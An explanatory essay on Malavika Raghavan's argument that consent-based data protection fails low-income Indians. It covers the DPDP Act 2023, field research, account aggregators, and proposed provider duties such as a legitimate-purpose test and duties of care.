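# Malavika Raghavan's critique of consent-based data protection in India and the alternatives she proposed

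## Raghavan's work and the place of consent in Indian law

Malavika Raghavan is an Indian lawyer who studies how digital technology affects people on low incomes. Between 2016 and 2020, she and her colleagues argued that asking people to read and agree to a notice about their data does not protect them, least of all those with little money or schooling, and that the law should put duties on the organisations that use the data. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 (the DPDP Act) instead makes consent the main ground on which a company may use personal data, and most of the duties it places on companies start only in May 2027.

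Raghavan came to the subject from finance. She qualified in India in 2008 and spent close to six years at the law firm Allen & Overy in London, working mostly on structured finance and bond issues. By her own account on the University of Michigan's page *Malavika Raghavan*, she left in 2014 to find out how large-scale finance affected "the person on the street". In 2016, in partnership with the Gates Foundation, she set up the Future of Finance Initiative at Dvara Research, a think tank that studies finance for low-income households. She led the initiative until 1 November 2020. Its agenda covered the decline of traditional go-betweens in finance, the governance of public digital infrastructure, and financial firms' growing use of customer data. Her work on consent falls mainly under the last of these.

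She later became a senior fellow at the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy law think tank, where she follows Indian regulation. Her doctoral research is on direct benefit transfer, India's system for paying welfare benefits digitally into recipients' bank accounts. LSE's page *Malavika Raghavan* lists the thesis under a provisional title. She has since submitted it, and in December 2025 she began a research fellowship at University College London on liability for autonomous decision systems.

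### How notice and consent works

Under the notice and consent model, an organisation may use personal data once it has told the person how it will use the data and the person has agreed. The DPDP Act gives the example of a woman who opens a bank account through the bank's mobile app. Banks must by law check their customers' identities, and she chooses to do this by live video. Before or when the bank asks for her data, it must give her a notice describing the data and the purpose. She taps a button to agree, whether or not she has read the notice, and the bank may then use the data for that purpose.

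Indian law calls the customer the data principal, meaning the person whom the data describe, and the bank the data fiduciary, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Under the Act, the customer's consent must be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and she must give it by a clear action. The notice must also explain how she can withdraw her consent and how she can complain, and she may choose to read it in English or in any of the 22 languages listed in the Constitution. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, but she bears the consequences of withdrawing, which for a bank customer could include losing the account.

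The consent model is attractive because it leaves the decision with the person concerned and lets a regulator check compliance by looking for a notice and a record of agreement. But the customer's protection then depends heavily on a decision made in a few seconds in front of a screen. If she cannot follow the notice, or is in no position to refuse, the bank may have what looks like a valid record of consent even though she is no safer than before.

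### From the privacy judgment to the 2023 Act

Until 2017 it was unclear whether Indians had a constitutional right to privacy. The government argued that they did not when it defended Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, against a challenge by K.S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge. In August 2017 nine judges of the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in his case that privacy is a fundamental right. Under the ruling, a state intrusion on privacy needs a basis in law, a legitimate aim and proportionate means.

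The judgment did not set detailed rules for companies, and the existing rules were limited. Rules issued in 2011 under the Information Technology Act required companies to obtain written consent, by letter, fax or email, before collecting sensitive data such as passwords or financial details. So Indian law already relied on consent before anyone drafted a general data protection statute.

A few weeks before the judgment, the government had appointed a committee under another retired Supreme Court judge, B.N. Srikrishna, to propose such a statute. The committee published a white paper in November 2017 and a report with a draft bill in July 2018. In the report, it accepted that notice and consent on the internet was broken, since consent forms were complex and mostly boilerplate. But it kept consent as a central ground for processing data and tried to repair it with stricter conditions. The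 terms "data principal" and "data fiduciary" come from this draft. The committee chose "data fiduciary" to show that the relationship was one of trust.

In December 2019 the government introduced its own version, the Personal Data Protection Bill. A joint parliamentary committee spent two years on it and recommended 81 amendments. The government withdrew the bill in August 2022 and that November published a much shorter draft, with fewer duties on providers. The lower house passed the new bill on 7 August 2023 and it became law on 11 August, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Constitutionality of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2026).

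The 2018 and 2019 texts would have let the regulator specify further "reasonable purposes" for which companies could use data without consent, and the 2019 bill named credit scoring and debt recovery as possible examples. The 2022 draft called the exceptions to consent "deemed consent". The Act renamed them "legitimate uses" and closed the list, so neither companies nor the regulator can add to it.

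### The grounds for using data

A data fiduciary may now use personal data for a lawful purpose only if the data principal has consented or the use is on the list of legitimate uses. Some entries on the list are narrow and uncontroversial, such as medical emergencies, epidemics, disasters and compliance with court orders. Employers may also use data for certain employment purposes. A business may use data that someone has volunteered for a particular purpose, unless she has indicated that she objects. For example, a pharmacy may text a receipt to a customer who gave her number and asked for one.

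The entries for the state are much broader. Public bodies may use personal data to carry out their functions under the law and to provide subsidies, benefits, services, certificates, licences and permits. For benefits, the Act requires either that the person has already consented to the use of her data for some state benefit or that the state already holds the data in a database the government has designated. Many welfare recipients will meet one of these conditions, so a department that pays them may not have to ask for consent.

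Private companies are in nearly the opposite position. The Act has no equivalent of legitimate interests, the ground in European law that lets an organisation use data without consent unless the person's rights outweigh its interest. A lender that wants to examine what is on an applicant's phone will usually need her consent. The closed list therefore makes Indian law rely more on consent than European law does in the commercial settings that Raghavan's team at Dvara studied.

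Consent under the Act covers only the data necessary for the stated purpose, a limit the customer cannot waive. In the Act's example, a telemedicine app asks for a user's contacts. Even if she agrees, her consent does not cover them, because the app does not need them to provide a consultation. This goes some way towards a legitimate-purpose test, a rule that data may be used only for purposes necessary to or compatible with the service, whatever the person has agreed to. But the company still writes the statement of purpose, and a broad purpose makes more data necessary.

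### Timetable and court challenge

The Act needed detailed rules before it could operate, and the government issued them on 13 November 2025, ten months after a first draft. The rules' definitions and their provisions on the Data Protection Board, which will hear complaints and impose penalties, took effect at once, as Rana, Gandhi and Chandghotia explain in *MeitY notifies final Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025*. Sharma's *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock* gives 13 May 2027 as the start date for the main operational rules. Until then, the 2011 rules continue to govern sensitive data.

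That date has not changed, despite one attempt to bring parts of the law into force sooner. The Takshashila Institution (2026) recorded that in January 2026 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology consulted Meta, Google, Apple and other technology firms about shorter deadlines. The ministry wanted some provisions to start immediately, including the government's power to demand information from companies and a set of exemptions from the Act, some of them for state agencies. Later accounts, including India Briefing's *India DPDP Act Compliance 2027* (2026), still give May 2027 as the compliance date.

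One part of the consent system, the registration of consent managers, has started earlier. A consent manager is a company through which people can give, review and withdraw consent to many organisations in one place. Firms have been able to apply to the Board for registration since 13 November 2026, as Verma (2026) notes in *DPDP Dilemma*, but the Board had no members to decide on applications. The ministry had invited applications for a chairperson and four members on 6 May, and on 14 November the appointments were still not final, an official told the Hindustan Times for *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). An empty Board would also be a problem under Raghavan's approach, because someone has to enforce the duties on providers.

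The Act also faces a challenge in the Supreme Court. Venkatesh Nayak, a campaigner for access to government information, filed the lead petition on 2 February 2026. He mainly challenges the Act's amendment to the Right to Information Act of 2005. Officials could previously withhold personal information if it had no bearing on public activity or if its release would invade someone's privacy without good reason, but they had to release it where the larger public interest justified doing so. The amended clause exempts all "information which relates to personal information" and drops the public-interest test. Nayak also objects to the exemptions for state agencies, the government's power to call for data, and its dominance of the committees that select the Board's members.

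On 16 February the court asked the government to respond, refused to suspend the Act and referred the case to a larger bench. Three judges heard arguments on 7 August. Roy reports in *Can there be blanket ban on disclosure of personal information?* that Justice Joymalya Bagchi described the issue as a choice between a blanket prohibition on disclosure and "a proportionate approach". On 27 October the same three judges took up another petition, from an association of 21 digital news publishers who object that the Act has no exemption for journalism. Roy and Chatterjee report in *Ambani, Adani-linked media groups among petitioners challenging data protection law* that the judges again declined to suspend the law without hearing the government, and set the next hearing for 17 November.

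Little of this litigation addresses the question Raghavan worked on. The law firm Fox Mandal summarises the main petitions in *SC Hears Petitions Challenging DPDP Act Provisions Diluting the RTI*, and none of the arguments it lists is that consent fails to protect ordinary customers. The journalists make nearly the opposite complaint, fearing that a reporter would need the consent of the person under investigation. A petition by Geeta Sheshu comes closer to Raghavan's concerns, because it objects that people harmed by a data breach have no right to compensation under the Act and that the Board depends on the executive. Even if the petitioners won on every listed point, banks and lenders would still ask their customers for consent.

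### Signed work and institutional texts

Much of the case against consent appeared in the name of Dvara Research or its partners, so it matters which texts name Raghavan as an author. The most substantial of these on data protection law from her Dvara years is *Effective Enforcement of a Data Protection Regime*, a working paper she wrote with Beni Chugh and other colleagues, which Dvara published in July 2018. It deals with supervision and argues that a regulator should concentrate on the firms that pose the greatest risk and should have a range of measures, from mild to severe, to use against them.

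Raghavan then wrote two shorter pieces for the Future of Privacy Forum, one in 2021 on executive power in India's new rules for online intermediaries and digital media, and another in 2022, *Are we there yet? The long road to nowhere*, on the withdrawn data protection bill. She has more recently written about the state. In a December 2024 post for the Socio-Legal Studies Association, part of a series she edited with Alexandra Sinclair, Giulia Gentile and Orla Lynskey, Raghavan (2024) asks how citizens can find out why a computer refused them something, and who is responsible for their legal entitlements if the system shuts them out.

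The institutional texts contain more of the argument about consent itself. Dvara produced *Privacy on the Line*, a 2017 field study, with CGAP, a financial-inclusion body housed at the World Bank, and the consultancy Dalberg. It then sent formal comments to the Srikrishna committee on its white paper, and to the government and Parliament on the 2018 and 2019 bills. Raghavan headed the Dvara team throughout, so these documents are good evidence of positions she helped to shape, but the positions are Dvara's and it would be a mistake to quote their wording as hers. CGAP's staff made similar proposals under their own names, which are less direct evidence of her views.

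In both its white paper and its final report, the Srikrishna committee cited research that Raghavan had led, and it relied on that research particularly for regulatory design and enforcement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's page *Malavika Raghavan*. Committees of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, have also cited her research. The Srikrishna committee's reliance is evidence that the research influenced its views on how a regulator should supervise companies. It does not show that Dvara persuaded the committee to move away from consent, and the 2018 draft bill suggests that Dvara did not.

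## Why consent fails low-income and low-literacy users

Consent protects people who understand the terms, can foresee later uses of their data and can realistically refuse. Raghavan argues that many Indians lack at least one of these abilities. The same people often have little chance of a remedy when something goes wrong, so she wants the law to make providers responsible for preventing harm. She makes most of this argument in *Data Protection* (BloombergQuint, 2018) and in *Building safe consumer data infrastructure in India* (around 2020), which she wrote with Anubhutie Singh, a policy analyst at Dvara.

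The 2018 article focuses mainly on who the users are. Raghavan thought lawmakers had in mind a middle-class person with a smartphone, even though 67% of Indian households earned less than Rs 10,000 a month and many families shared one phone. She also cited figures showing that 79% of Indian women used mobile phones but only 20% owned one. A system that asks for consent through a phone assumes the person holding it is the person the data describes. If a woman uses her husband's phone, the request may reach him instead of her.

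### The 2017 field study

Raghavan drew on interviews for *Privacy on the Line*, the study by Dvara, CGAP and Dalberg. Dalberg dates the research to between September and November 2017. In The Quint's *Indians Don't Care About Privacy Of Personal Data, Right?*, Raghavan and her colleagues Chugh and Aggarwal describe a sample of 50 people, 30 men and 20 women, half urban and half rural, in Maharashtra, Uttarakhand, Tamil Nadu and Delhi.

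The participants included farmers who could not read, migrant workers, and social media users from the slums of Mumbai. All earned less than $10 a day, according to *Making consent count for data protection* (2018), a Mint newspaper article that Dalberg describes as its own. Researchers spent two to three hours with each person at home, in a shop or on a farm. They used human-centred design, which combines long interviews with observation and often seeks out "extreme users", people who feel a common need more sharply than most. Participants worked through scenario cards, drew maps of whom they trusted, and responded to mock consent forms.

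Most participants had experienced fraud, especially from callers pretending to be someone else, and did not know how to protect themselves or where to complain. Many blamed themselves. Women faced a particular risk to their reputations, and some withheld phone numbers or photos to avoid it. Participants had not expected that a company could pass their details to third parties, and they wanted companies to tell them when it happened. They generally trusted the government but not the individuals who worked for it, and they named agents of banks and mobile networks as common sources of leaks. One woman in Uttarakhand refused to put a price on her identity documents and phone number, but said she would share them if someone guaranteed that nobody would misuse them.

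Fifty long interviews can reveal problems that a questionnaire would miss and how people reason about them, but not how common those problems are in India. The team also did not interview richer people for comparison, so the study does not establish that poor people understand less or suffer more.

The fraud finding also supports imposing duties on providers more directly than it supports the claim that consent has failed. Impersonators do not ask for consent, and the published accounts do not cover how the callers got people's numbers. If a bank's agent sold the numbers, a clearer consent form would not have helped.

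### Understanding the terms

In 2018, about 313 million Indians aged 15 and over could not read and write a short, simple statement about their daily lives, according to an estimate in the Wadhwani Foundation's *Adopting Technology for Improving Adult Literacy* (2023). A written notice is useless to them unless someone reads it out or explains it. The Mint article made the same point, using a figure of roughly 300 million.

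Privacy policies are hard to understand even for people who can read. In *Disclosures in privacy policies* (2018), Bailey, Parsheera and colleagues examined the policies of Google, WhatsApp, Uber, the shopping site Flipkart and the payments firm Paytm. The policies ran from 819 to 3,355 words and required a college-level command of English. Only Google offered its policy in Indian languages.

The researchers then gave each of 155 English-reading students at colleges and universities in Delhi one of the policies and asked ten questions about it, to be answered "yes", "no", "not specified" or "can't say". *Consent as an Instrument to Protect User Privacy* (Bailey 2019) reports an average score of 5.3 out of 10. That is not much better than guessing, since "can't say" was never correct and picking at random among the other three answers would have averaged about 3.3. Law students scored 5.2,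 slightly below the other students. On one policy, 97% correctly answered a question about permitted uses of the data, but only 25% correctly answered one about sharing it with third parties.

This is good evidence that such notices do not inform people. But the test is weak evidence about low-income users in particular, because all the students were educated. People with less education would presumably do worse, though nobody in this study measured by how much. If graduates also fail to understand what they agree to, the defect is in the notices, and Raghavan's special concern for the poor has to depend more on what happens when poor people refuse consent or come to harm.

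People may also agree without relying on the terms at all. Raghavan spoke to a Chennai shopkeeper she calls Shanthi, who was sure her bank would never share her information. It was a public bank, she had borrowed from it before, and the manager knew her. Judging the manager's character was a sensible way for Shanthi to decide whether to trust him, but it could not show her what the bank's terms allowed.

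### Foreseeing later uses

Even a customer who understands every word of a consent notice has to weigh an immediate benefit against harms that may come years later. Raghavan and Singh draw on the economist Alessandro Acquisti's work on "immediate gratification bias", the tendency to give the present too much weight relative to all later periods. A borrower who needs money this week gives full weight to the loan and much less to the possibility of identity theft next year. Better information may not correct this, since she may know about the risk and still underrate it.

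Small risks also add up. Suppose 20 companies hold a woman's phone number and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 18%, which is hard for her to judge when she sees each consent request separately. Companies can also infer new facts from her data after she has agreed, which I-CONnect's *Looking Beyond Individual Privacy* identifies as a gap in traditional consent.

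*Nobody should control the end user* (Athar, Gosain and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that people misjudge these consequences. It reports a survey of 428 Indian internet users about cookie banners, the pop-ups that ask permission to track a website's visitors. About 68% said banners did not clearly explain what the cookies were for. At least 37% believed websites did not track or profile them. Of the 190 people who said they would never share their browsing history with third parties, 30 also said they always accepted cookies, which can let third parties follow them from site to site.

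The researchers attribute such contradictions partly to ignorance of how cookies work, but they also mention fatigue, and the survey cannot separate the two. They recruited respondents through social media, cold emails and their own networks. Most were students and professionals, and just over half lived in the state of Uttar Pradesh. Like the sample of Delhi students, this one included few poorer or less educated users.

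### The cost of refusing

Most services make users either accept all the terms or go without, which Raghavan and Singh call a false choice. CGAP's *Data Protection and Financial Inclusion* likewise argues that people who need a service are inclined to click "yes" whatever they think of the terms.

Refusing to share data can hurt a poor borrower more than a rich one, because a lender may have no other information about her. According to UCLA Anderson Review, a working paper by Agarwal, Kundu and colleagues found that a large online lender in India approved significantly fewer loans after tighter privacy protection left it with less data to use. Those most likely to lose out included young, low-income and first-time borrowers and people from historically marginalised communities. The finding supports Raghavan's point about the pressure to agree. It also suggests a risk in her remedy, since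 a rule that keeps data from lenders could shut out the same borrowers.

CGAP ran an experiment in India, described in its *Data Privacy Concerns Influence Financial Behaviors in India, Kenya*, with customers of Eko, a money transfer business that works through small shops. People sending money could refuse to let Eko use personal data, such as their phone number and location, for marketing and pay the normal fee, or they could agree and get Rs 20 off. The discount was substantial, since about two-thirds of customers faced a fee of between Rs 30 and Rs 80.

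CGAP collected 210 choices before the Covid-19 lockdowns and 632 during them. Most customers turned the discount down in both periods, though more accepted it during the lockdowns. The second sample included customers from North India, who were more willing to accept, so the pandemic may not explain the whole change. But need was the main reason people gave for accepting. One said that Rs 20 would buy a kilogram of vegetables. Customers sending the smallest amounts were the least likely to take the discount, even though it was worth most to them as a share of the fee. CGAP suggests that fear of fraud may explain this.

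In Kenya, 52% of low-income customers chose the more expensive of two real loans because it had stronger privacy protection. These choices are stronger evidence than CGAP's earlier experiments, which used hypothetical loans, a limitation CGAP acknowledges in *Study Shows Kenyan Borrowers Value Data Privacy, Even During Pandemic*. The preference may not hold everywhere, since in Indonesia, smartphone users in focus groups for the Center for Financial Inclusion's *Privacy Perceptions, Attitudes, and Behaviors* were unwilling to pay extra to protect their data.

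These experiments refute the idea that poor people do not care about privacy, but they also complicate Raghavan's argument. Eko's customers received a short, clear offer about one use of their data, and most refused it. They had a meaningful choice because refusing cost them only Rs 20 and they could still send money, whereas a loan applicant who refuses may get no loan. CGAP saw an opportunity for voluntary self-regulation because it expected customers to choose and pay for products with better protection. That would do little for customers who give up their data because they need the money, which was the main reason people gave for taking Eko's discount.

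### Whether better design can repair consent

Some of the field study's findings support improving consent. Participants preferred spoken, pictorial or video explanations to pages of small print, and those who could read liked them too. The team also tried out "bite-sized" consent, which gives people who share less data a reduced service instead of none, and was surprised that people liked it. The Mint article ended by calling on India to "fix consent". In their law journal article on the reading test, Bailey, Parsheera and colleagues (2022) similarly argued that consent could work only if companies drafted and designed their notices better.

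The cookie survey gives this view some support. Half the respondents said the "Reject" button was hard to find. When shown a banner with "Consent" and "Do not consent" buttons, 45% chose to refuse and 11% to consent. When shown another banner that had no such refusal button and could not be closed, 46% agreed. The banners came from different websites and had different wording, and people were responding to screenshots, so the buttons may not explain all of the difference, but they probably explain some of it.

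But people may still not understand a privacy notice even when refusing is easier. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, the legal scholar Omri Ben-Shahar and a co-author tested privacy notices that followed recommended "best practices" and found that they changed neither what people understood nor what they did. Ben-Shahar had already argued that such disclosures were useless, and the participants were not low-income Indians hearing an explanation in their own language. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people will understand a video because they prefer it. The published accounts of the field study report which formats people liked and that simple visuals made them more aware and confident, but give no test scores.

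### Account aggregators

India has made an unusually ambitious attempt to improve consent through account aggregators, licensed firms that pass on financial data with the customer's consent. When a tailor applies for a loan and the lender wants her bank statements, the lender sends a request through the aggregator. She approves it electronically, and her bank sends the statements to the lender through the aggregator. The aggregator cannot store the data or use them for anything else, and the system keeps a record of each transfer. She can also withdraw her consent.

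The Reserve Bank of India issued the account aggregator framework in 2016. In *Regulatory framework for account aggregators*, the bank's deputy governor, Rao (2021), said that customers had "full control" over the information they shared and that the design would largely address privacy concerns. *Data Empowerment And Protection Architecture* (Prajapati, Mali and Mehta, 2020), a draft from the government think tank NITI Aayog, presented consent-based sharing as a way to speed up financial inclusion. Kapoor (2023) judged that the framework embodied exceptionally well the principles of privacy by design, which means building protection into a system from the start.

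Raghavan and Singh took the benefits seriously. They cited a 2008 government committee report that put the transaction costs of small loans at 12.95% of the loan at one Indian bank and 8.62% at another. Faster access to reliable data could reduce these costs, but customers would gain only if lenders passed on the savings or used the data to offer more suitable products. They also thought the system's designers appeared to take privacy seriously, unlike those of India's earlier large data systems.

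Raghavan and Singh objected to relying on consent as the main protection. Aggregators partly address the complaint about comprehension, because a request that names the data, the recipient and the purpose is much easier to understand than a general privacy policy. They also limit what a lender can collect without the customer noticing. But the customer still has to judge what the lender may do with her statements later, and a one-tap approval gives her little reason to stop and think. If she refuses, the lender can still turn her down. Raghavan and Singh added that a system designed around smartphones might not work for the many Indians with basic phones and poor connections, and called for better ways to take consent on those phones.

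Later assessments point in a similar direction. In *Strengthening the account aggregator ecosystem*, Jain credits the framework with making consent more specific and easier to audit, but finds that it needs further changes before the consent is meaningful. In CGAP's *Trust and Awareness Will Be Key for Open Finance Adoption in India*, 73% of people unwilling to use an aggregator said they were uncomfortable with a third party, even though aggregators were supposed to make sharing safer.

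India's account aggregator system has grown rapidly despite this. By December 2024 customers had linked 120 million accounts, up from 39 million a year earlier, and lenders had used the system to make more than $10 billion in loans since 2021, according to CGAP's *Convenience Drives Rapid Adoption of Account Aggregators in India*. These figures show that the system is useful, but not whether borrowers understood the consent requests or felt able to refuse them.

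The framework does more for redress than an ordinary consent form because it requires a complaints procedure and records who received what data. A borrower who never consented could use that record to prove it. But if the borrower did consent and the lender then harmed them, the record would support the lender, unless the law also limits what lenders may do with data they obtained properly.

### Consent kept, with duties added

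Raghavan and Singh wrote that consent was "necessary but not sufficient" and called for accountability systems and access controls that would work "independent of consent". In the 2018 article, Raghavan also proposed rights for users, including a right to opt out of data collection, and obligations on providers at every stage from collection to deletion. Companies would have to handle data as users reasonably expected and avoid causing harms such as financial loss, discrimination and identity theft, with penalties if they failed.

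This position fits what people said in the field study. According to Dalberg's summary, they wanted laws that would protect them automatically, but they also wanted to know how organisations would use their data and to exercise control by giving consent. The two demands are compatible if consent lets people keep their photos or location private for their own reasons, without making them responsible for every risk that follows when they agree.

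CGAP also called consent necessary but no longer sufficient, and Takshashila Institution's *A Data Protection Framework for India* proposed a "ConsentPlus" model in which a company's accountability would matter at least as much as the customer's consent. An article on the Center for Global Development's website goes further, describing a growing recognition that consent no longer works to protect people's data. Raghavan's stated view is closer to Takshashila's.

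Even when consent fails, providers should carry the burden only if they are better placed than users to prevent the harm. Raghavan has a strong case that they are. A lender knows what it plans to do with the data, while the borrower has to guess, and the lender can fix a dangerous practice once for all its customers. Whether it will do so depends on what the law forbids and who enforces it.

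## Legitimate purposes and duties on providers

Dvara Research set out its position on provider duties most clearly in its *Comments to the Joint Parliamentary Committee* (2020), a submission on the 2019 bill that names no individual author. Dvara asked Parliament to make "fair and reasonable processing" an overarching obligation on data fiduciaries and on data processors, the firms that handle data on their behalf. This obligation would bind a lender whether or not it relied on the borrower's consent. Dvara also objected that some rights and duties in the bill applied only where there was "harm". Under that condition, a borrower may have to wait for the damage and then prove what caused it.

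Raghavan's former colleagues Srikara Prasad and Beni Chugh made similar demands of the 2022 draft in *Protecting the users*, published in ThePrint. They wanted limits on why providers could process data, how much they could process and for how long. They also wanted a regulator independent of both government and industry.

"Fair and reasonable" leaves a lot to interpretation. CGAP proposed a more specific test, the legitimate-purpose test. It is one way to provide the protection "independent of consent" that Raghavan and Singh called for, but CGAP's posts on the test do not mention Raghavan or Dvara, so the details are CGAP's own. CGAP's wider aim was also close to Raghavan and Singh's. In *Making Data Work for the Poor*, Medine and Murthy argued for moving responsibility from customers to the firms that collect and use their data.

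### The legitimate-purpose test

Under the test, a provider may collect, create, use and share only the data necessary for, or compatible with, the uses it has disclosed. It may not keep data in a form that identifies the customer once it no longer needs the data for those uses. CGAP's *3 Data Protection Approaches That Go Beyond Consent* gives servicing accounts, processing payments, security and auditing as examples of legitimate purposes. Providers could try new uses consistent with the service, and could use robustly de-identified data more freely.

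The main feature of CGAP's version of the test is that consent cannot override it. With an ordinary privacy notice, a company can expand what it may do with customers' data by adding a line and getting them to tap "agree". Under the test, the added line would have no effect, and all customers would have the same protection whatever they had agreed to.

Suppose a woman applies for a Rs 5,000 loan through an app, which asks for access to her phone's contact list. She taps "allow", and the app uses the list to help decide whether to lend to her. Branch, which lends in Africa, has used contact lists, call logs and text message records this way, according to CGAP's *The Time for Data Protection Legislation Is Now*. The woman gets the loan but later misses a payment, and the lender's staff ring her brother, neighbour and employer to tell them she owes money.

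Under notice and consent, a lender that rang a borrower's employer about a debt could point to a consent screen that mentioned recovery. CGAP's test removes that defence, but the lender could still say it was collecting a debt, which CGAP's *India's Proposed Data Protection Bill Breaks from Notice and Consent* includes among the legitimate purposes. Debt collection justifies ringing the borrower, whose number the lender already has, but the lender does not need her employer's number to remind her. CGAP also wants uses of data to match customers' reasonable expectations, which supports this reading because she would hardly have expected the lender to ring her employer.

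But the lender would be the first to interpret the test, and it has good reason to interpret it in its own favour. In *Towards a data protection framework for India*, Bhandari, Kak and colleagues (2018) saw this danger in any "legitimate purpose" ground and called for safeguards such as a direct link between the data and the purpose. With such a link required, the lender would have to show why it needed the neighbour's number to recover the borrower's debt.

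A regulator can also settle common cases in advance. In its digital lending guidelines of September 2022, the Reserve Bank barred the apps of lenders it regulates from accessing borrowers' contact lists, call logs and media files, even if the borrower agrees. India therefore already has a data rule that does not depend on consent, though only in one sector and for a few kinds of data. The rule is easy to check because anyone can see which permissions an app requests, but it does little about apps run by lenders the Reserve Bank does not supervise.

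### Legitimate interests and legitimate uses

Despite its similar name, Europe's legitimate interests ground permits a company to use data without consent, whereas CGAP's test forbids some uses even with consent. The company must identify an interest, show that it needs the data to pursue it, and weigh that interest against the person's rights. The lender has a genuine interest in getting its money back, but its calls would probably fail the European test because it has less intrusive ways to collect and the humiliation weighs heavily against it.

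The company carries out this assessment itself, and a regulator may never review it. Access Now's *Assessing India's proposed data protection framework* (2018) warned India against adopting the ground without strict limits. A country could adopt both rules, using legitimate interests to spare people pointless consent requests and a legitimate-purpose test to restrict what companies may do with the data they hold.

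The DPDP Act's closed list of legitimate uses is different again. *The Structural Hole In India's Data Protection Law* (Chakravarty, 2026) counts nine uses on it. The entry most likely to cover the loan app is the one for volunteered data, but the app would struggle to meet two of the conditions set out in Bar and Bench's *Voluntary Provision of Data under the DPDP Act*, that the data is really given voluntarily and that it is used only for the original purpose. A borrower who taps "allow" because the app will not otherwise run has not clearly volunteered anything. Even if she has, she shared her contacts so that the lender could assess her, and the lender used them to pressure her.

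The Act may protect the people in the contact list better than it protects the borrower. Their names and numbers are their own personal data, and they never agreed to its use, so the lender arguably breaks the law when it calls them. The lender might rely on an exemption that lifts most of the Act's requirements when the purpose is to find out the finances and assets of someone who has defaulted on a loan from a financial institution. That exemption does not cover shaming a borrower in front of her employer, but a lender might describe the call to her brother as an enquiry about her assets.

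### The objection from autonomy

A rule that applies regardless of consent stops adults from making some choices about their own data. *Responses to the White Paper of the Committee of Experts* (2019), from Harvard's FXB Center for Health and Human Rights, describes consent as "an expression of human autonomy". On that view, the legitimate-purpose test is paternalistic because it replaces the customer's judgement with a regulator's.

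Eko does not need to market to people to send their money, so a strict regulator might decide that marketing was incompatible with the service. The customers who chose the discount in CGAP's experiment with Eko would then be worse off, and it is hard to see who would gain.

Anja Kovacs, then director of the Internet Democracy Project, a digital rights group, rejected the idea that privacy is something a person can trade. In a discussion recorded in Internet Democracy Project's *Consent, accountability and processing under the data protection law*, she said that people cannot sign away any other fundamental right by contract, and that nobody can sign herself into slavery. The comparison goes too far if it covers marketing messages, which a customer can stop. It is stronger against the loan app, where the borrower had little real choice and the damage to her reputation may be permanent. The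 lender also used data about people who had no say, and the borrower's autonomy cannot justify giving away their privacy.

The objection is therefore stronger against a single rule for every use than against mandatory limits in general. A law could ban a short list of dangerous practices and leave optional, low-risk uses to consent. That would restrict less than CGAP proposed, but it fits Raghavan and Singh's view that consent is necessary but not sufficient.

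### Accountability, care and loyalty

A purpose test restricts what a provider may do with data. Lawmakers can also impose duties on the provider. Under provider accountability, it answers for the effects of its data use, whether or not the person consented. A duty of care requires it to take reasonable steps to avoid harming the people whose data it uses. A fiduciary duty is stricter and requires it to put their interests before its own.

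Rahul Matthan, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, made an early case for accountability in India. He presented it in *Beyond Consent*, a discussion paper for the Takshashila Institution, and in a 2017 interview with Founding Fuel, *Consent isn't enough to protect data. We need accountability*. His model gives people rights over their data and holds companies responsible for respecting those rights, so a signed consent form no longer excuses a company that causes harm.

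Matthan doubted that a duty alone would make companies behave. He proposed "learned intermediaries", independent auditors who would check companies on behalf of customers who could not do so themselves. According to CGAP, an auditor would first check the questions a lender put to its software for forbidden factors such as caste or gender. The auditor would then compare the software's inputs with its outputs, and examine the algorithm itself only if the results looked discriminatory. Auditors would also suggest fixes, and customers would in time move to the companies with the fairest systems.

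The last step is the weakest, because it relies on customers to understand audit results when many of them cannot understand a privacy notice. The audits could still help those customers if a regulator acted on the findings. In the loan-app case, an auditor might discover, before anyone complained, that recovery staff could open borrowers' contact lists.

Under accountability alone, the lender could make its calls but would have to answer for the consequences, for example if the borrower lost her job. If the lender were liable for every harm it caused, however careful it was, its burden could be heavier than under a duty of care. If the borrower first had to prove that the calls caused her to lose her job, the burden might be light.

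A duty of care would apply before anything went wrong. The lender would have to foresee that calls to a borrower's employer might do damage, keep contact lists away from its recovery staff and monitor its agents. If it did this and an agent still made the calls, it might have met its duty. Under a fiduciary duty, the lender could not use the borrower's contacts against her for its own benefit, even if it took great care and no measurable harm followed.

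Full loyalty is an odd duty to impose on a lender, though, because a borrower's interests conflict with the lender's once she defaults. A lender that always put hers first might never charge a late fee or go to court. Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a related objection in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), which was mainly about platforms such as Facebook. They doubted that a company could be loyal to both its users and its shareholders, because directors owe duties to shareholders, whose returns may depend on exploiting users' data.

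The legal scholar Jack Balkin, who developed the idea of information fiduciaries, replied that directors must pursue profit within the law, so a statutory duty to users would take priority. That resolves the legal conflict but not the commercial one, since a company that profits from a practice will read its duty as narrowly as it can. Balkin's standard is also fairly modest. In remarks that CGAP quotes, he accepts that companies may make money from personal data but objects to their using it "in unexpected ways to the disadvantage of people who use their services". This would allow late fees and reminders but rule out the call to the employer. CGAP's purpose test gives the same answers because it also relies on what customers reasonably expect, so calling lenders fiduciaries adds little except an argument about shareholders.

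### Supervising the providers

These duties would help the borrower only if someone enforced them. The 2018 working paper that Raghavan wrote with Chugh and other colleagues combines risk-based supervision with graduated sanctions. A regulator that ranked firms by the harm they could do would place a lender holding the contact lists of a million poor borrowers far above a shop with a mailing list.

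Graduated sanctions draw on the theory of responsive regulation, which Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out in 1992. The regulator starts with persuasion and moves to harsher measures if a firm does not respond, and the threat of those measures makes persuasion more effective. In the loan app example, the regulator might first warn the lender, then order it to delete the lists, then fine it, and finally stop it from processing data. Starting with a warning makes sense if the lender has been careless, but the regulator should be able to go straight to the severe measures if the lender harasses borrowers as a matter of policy.

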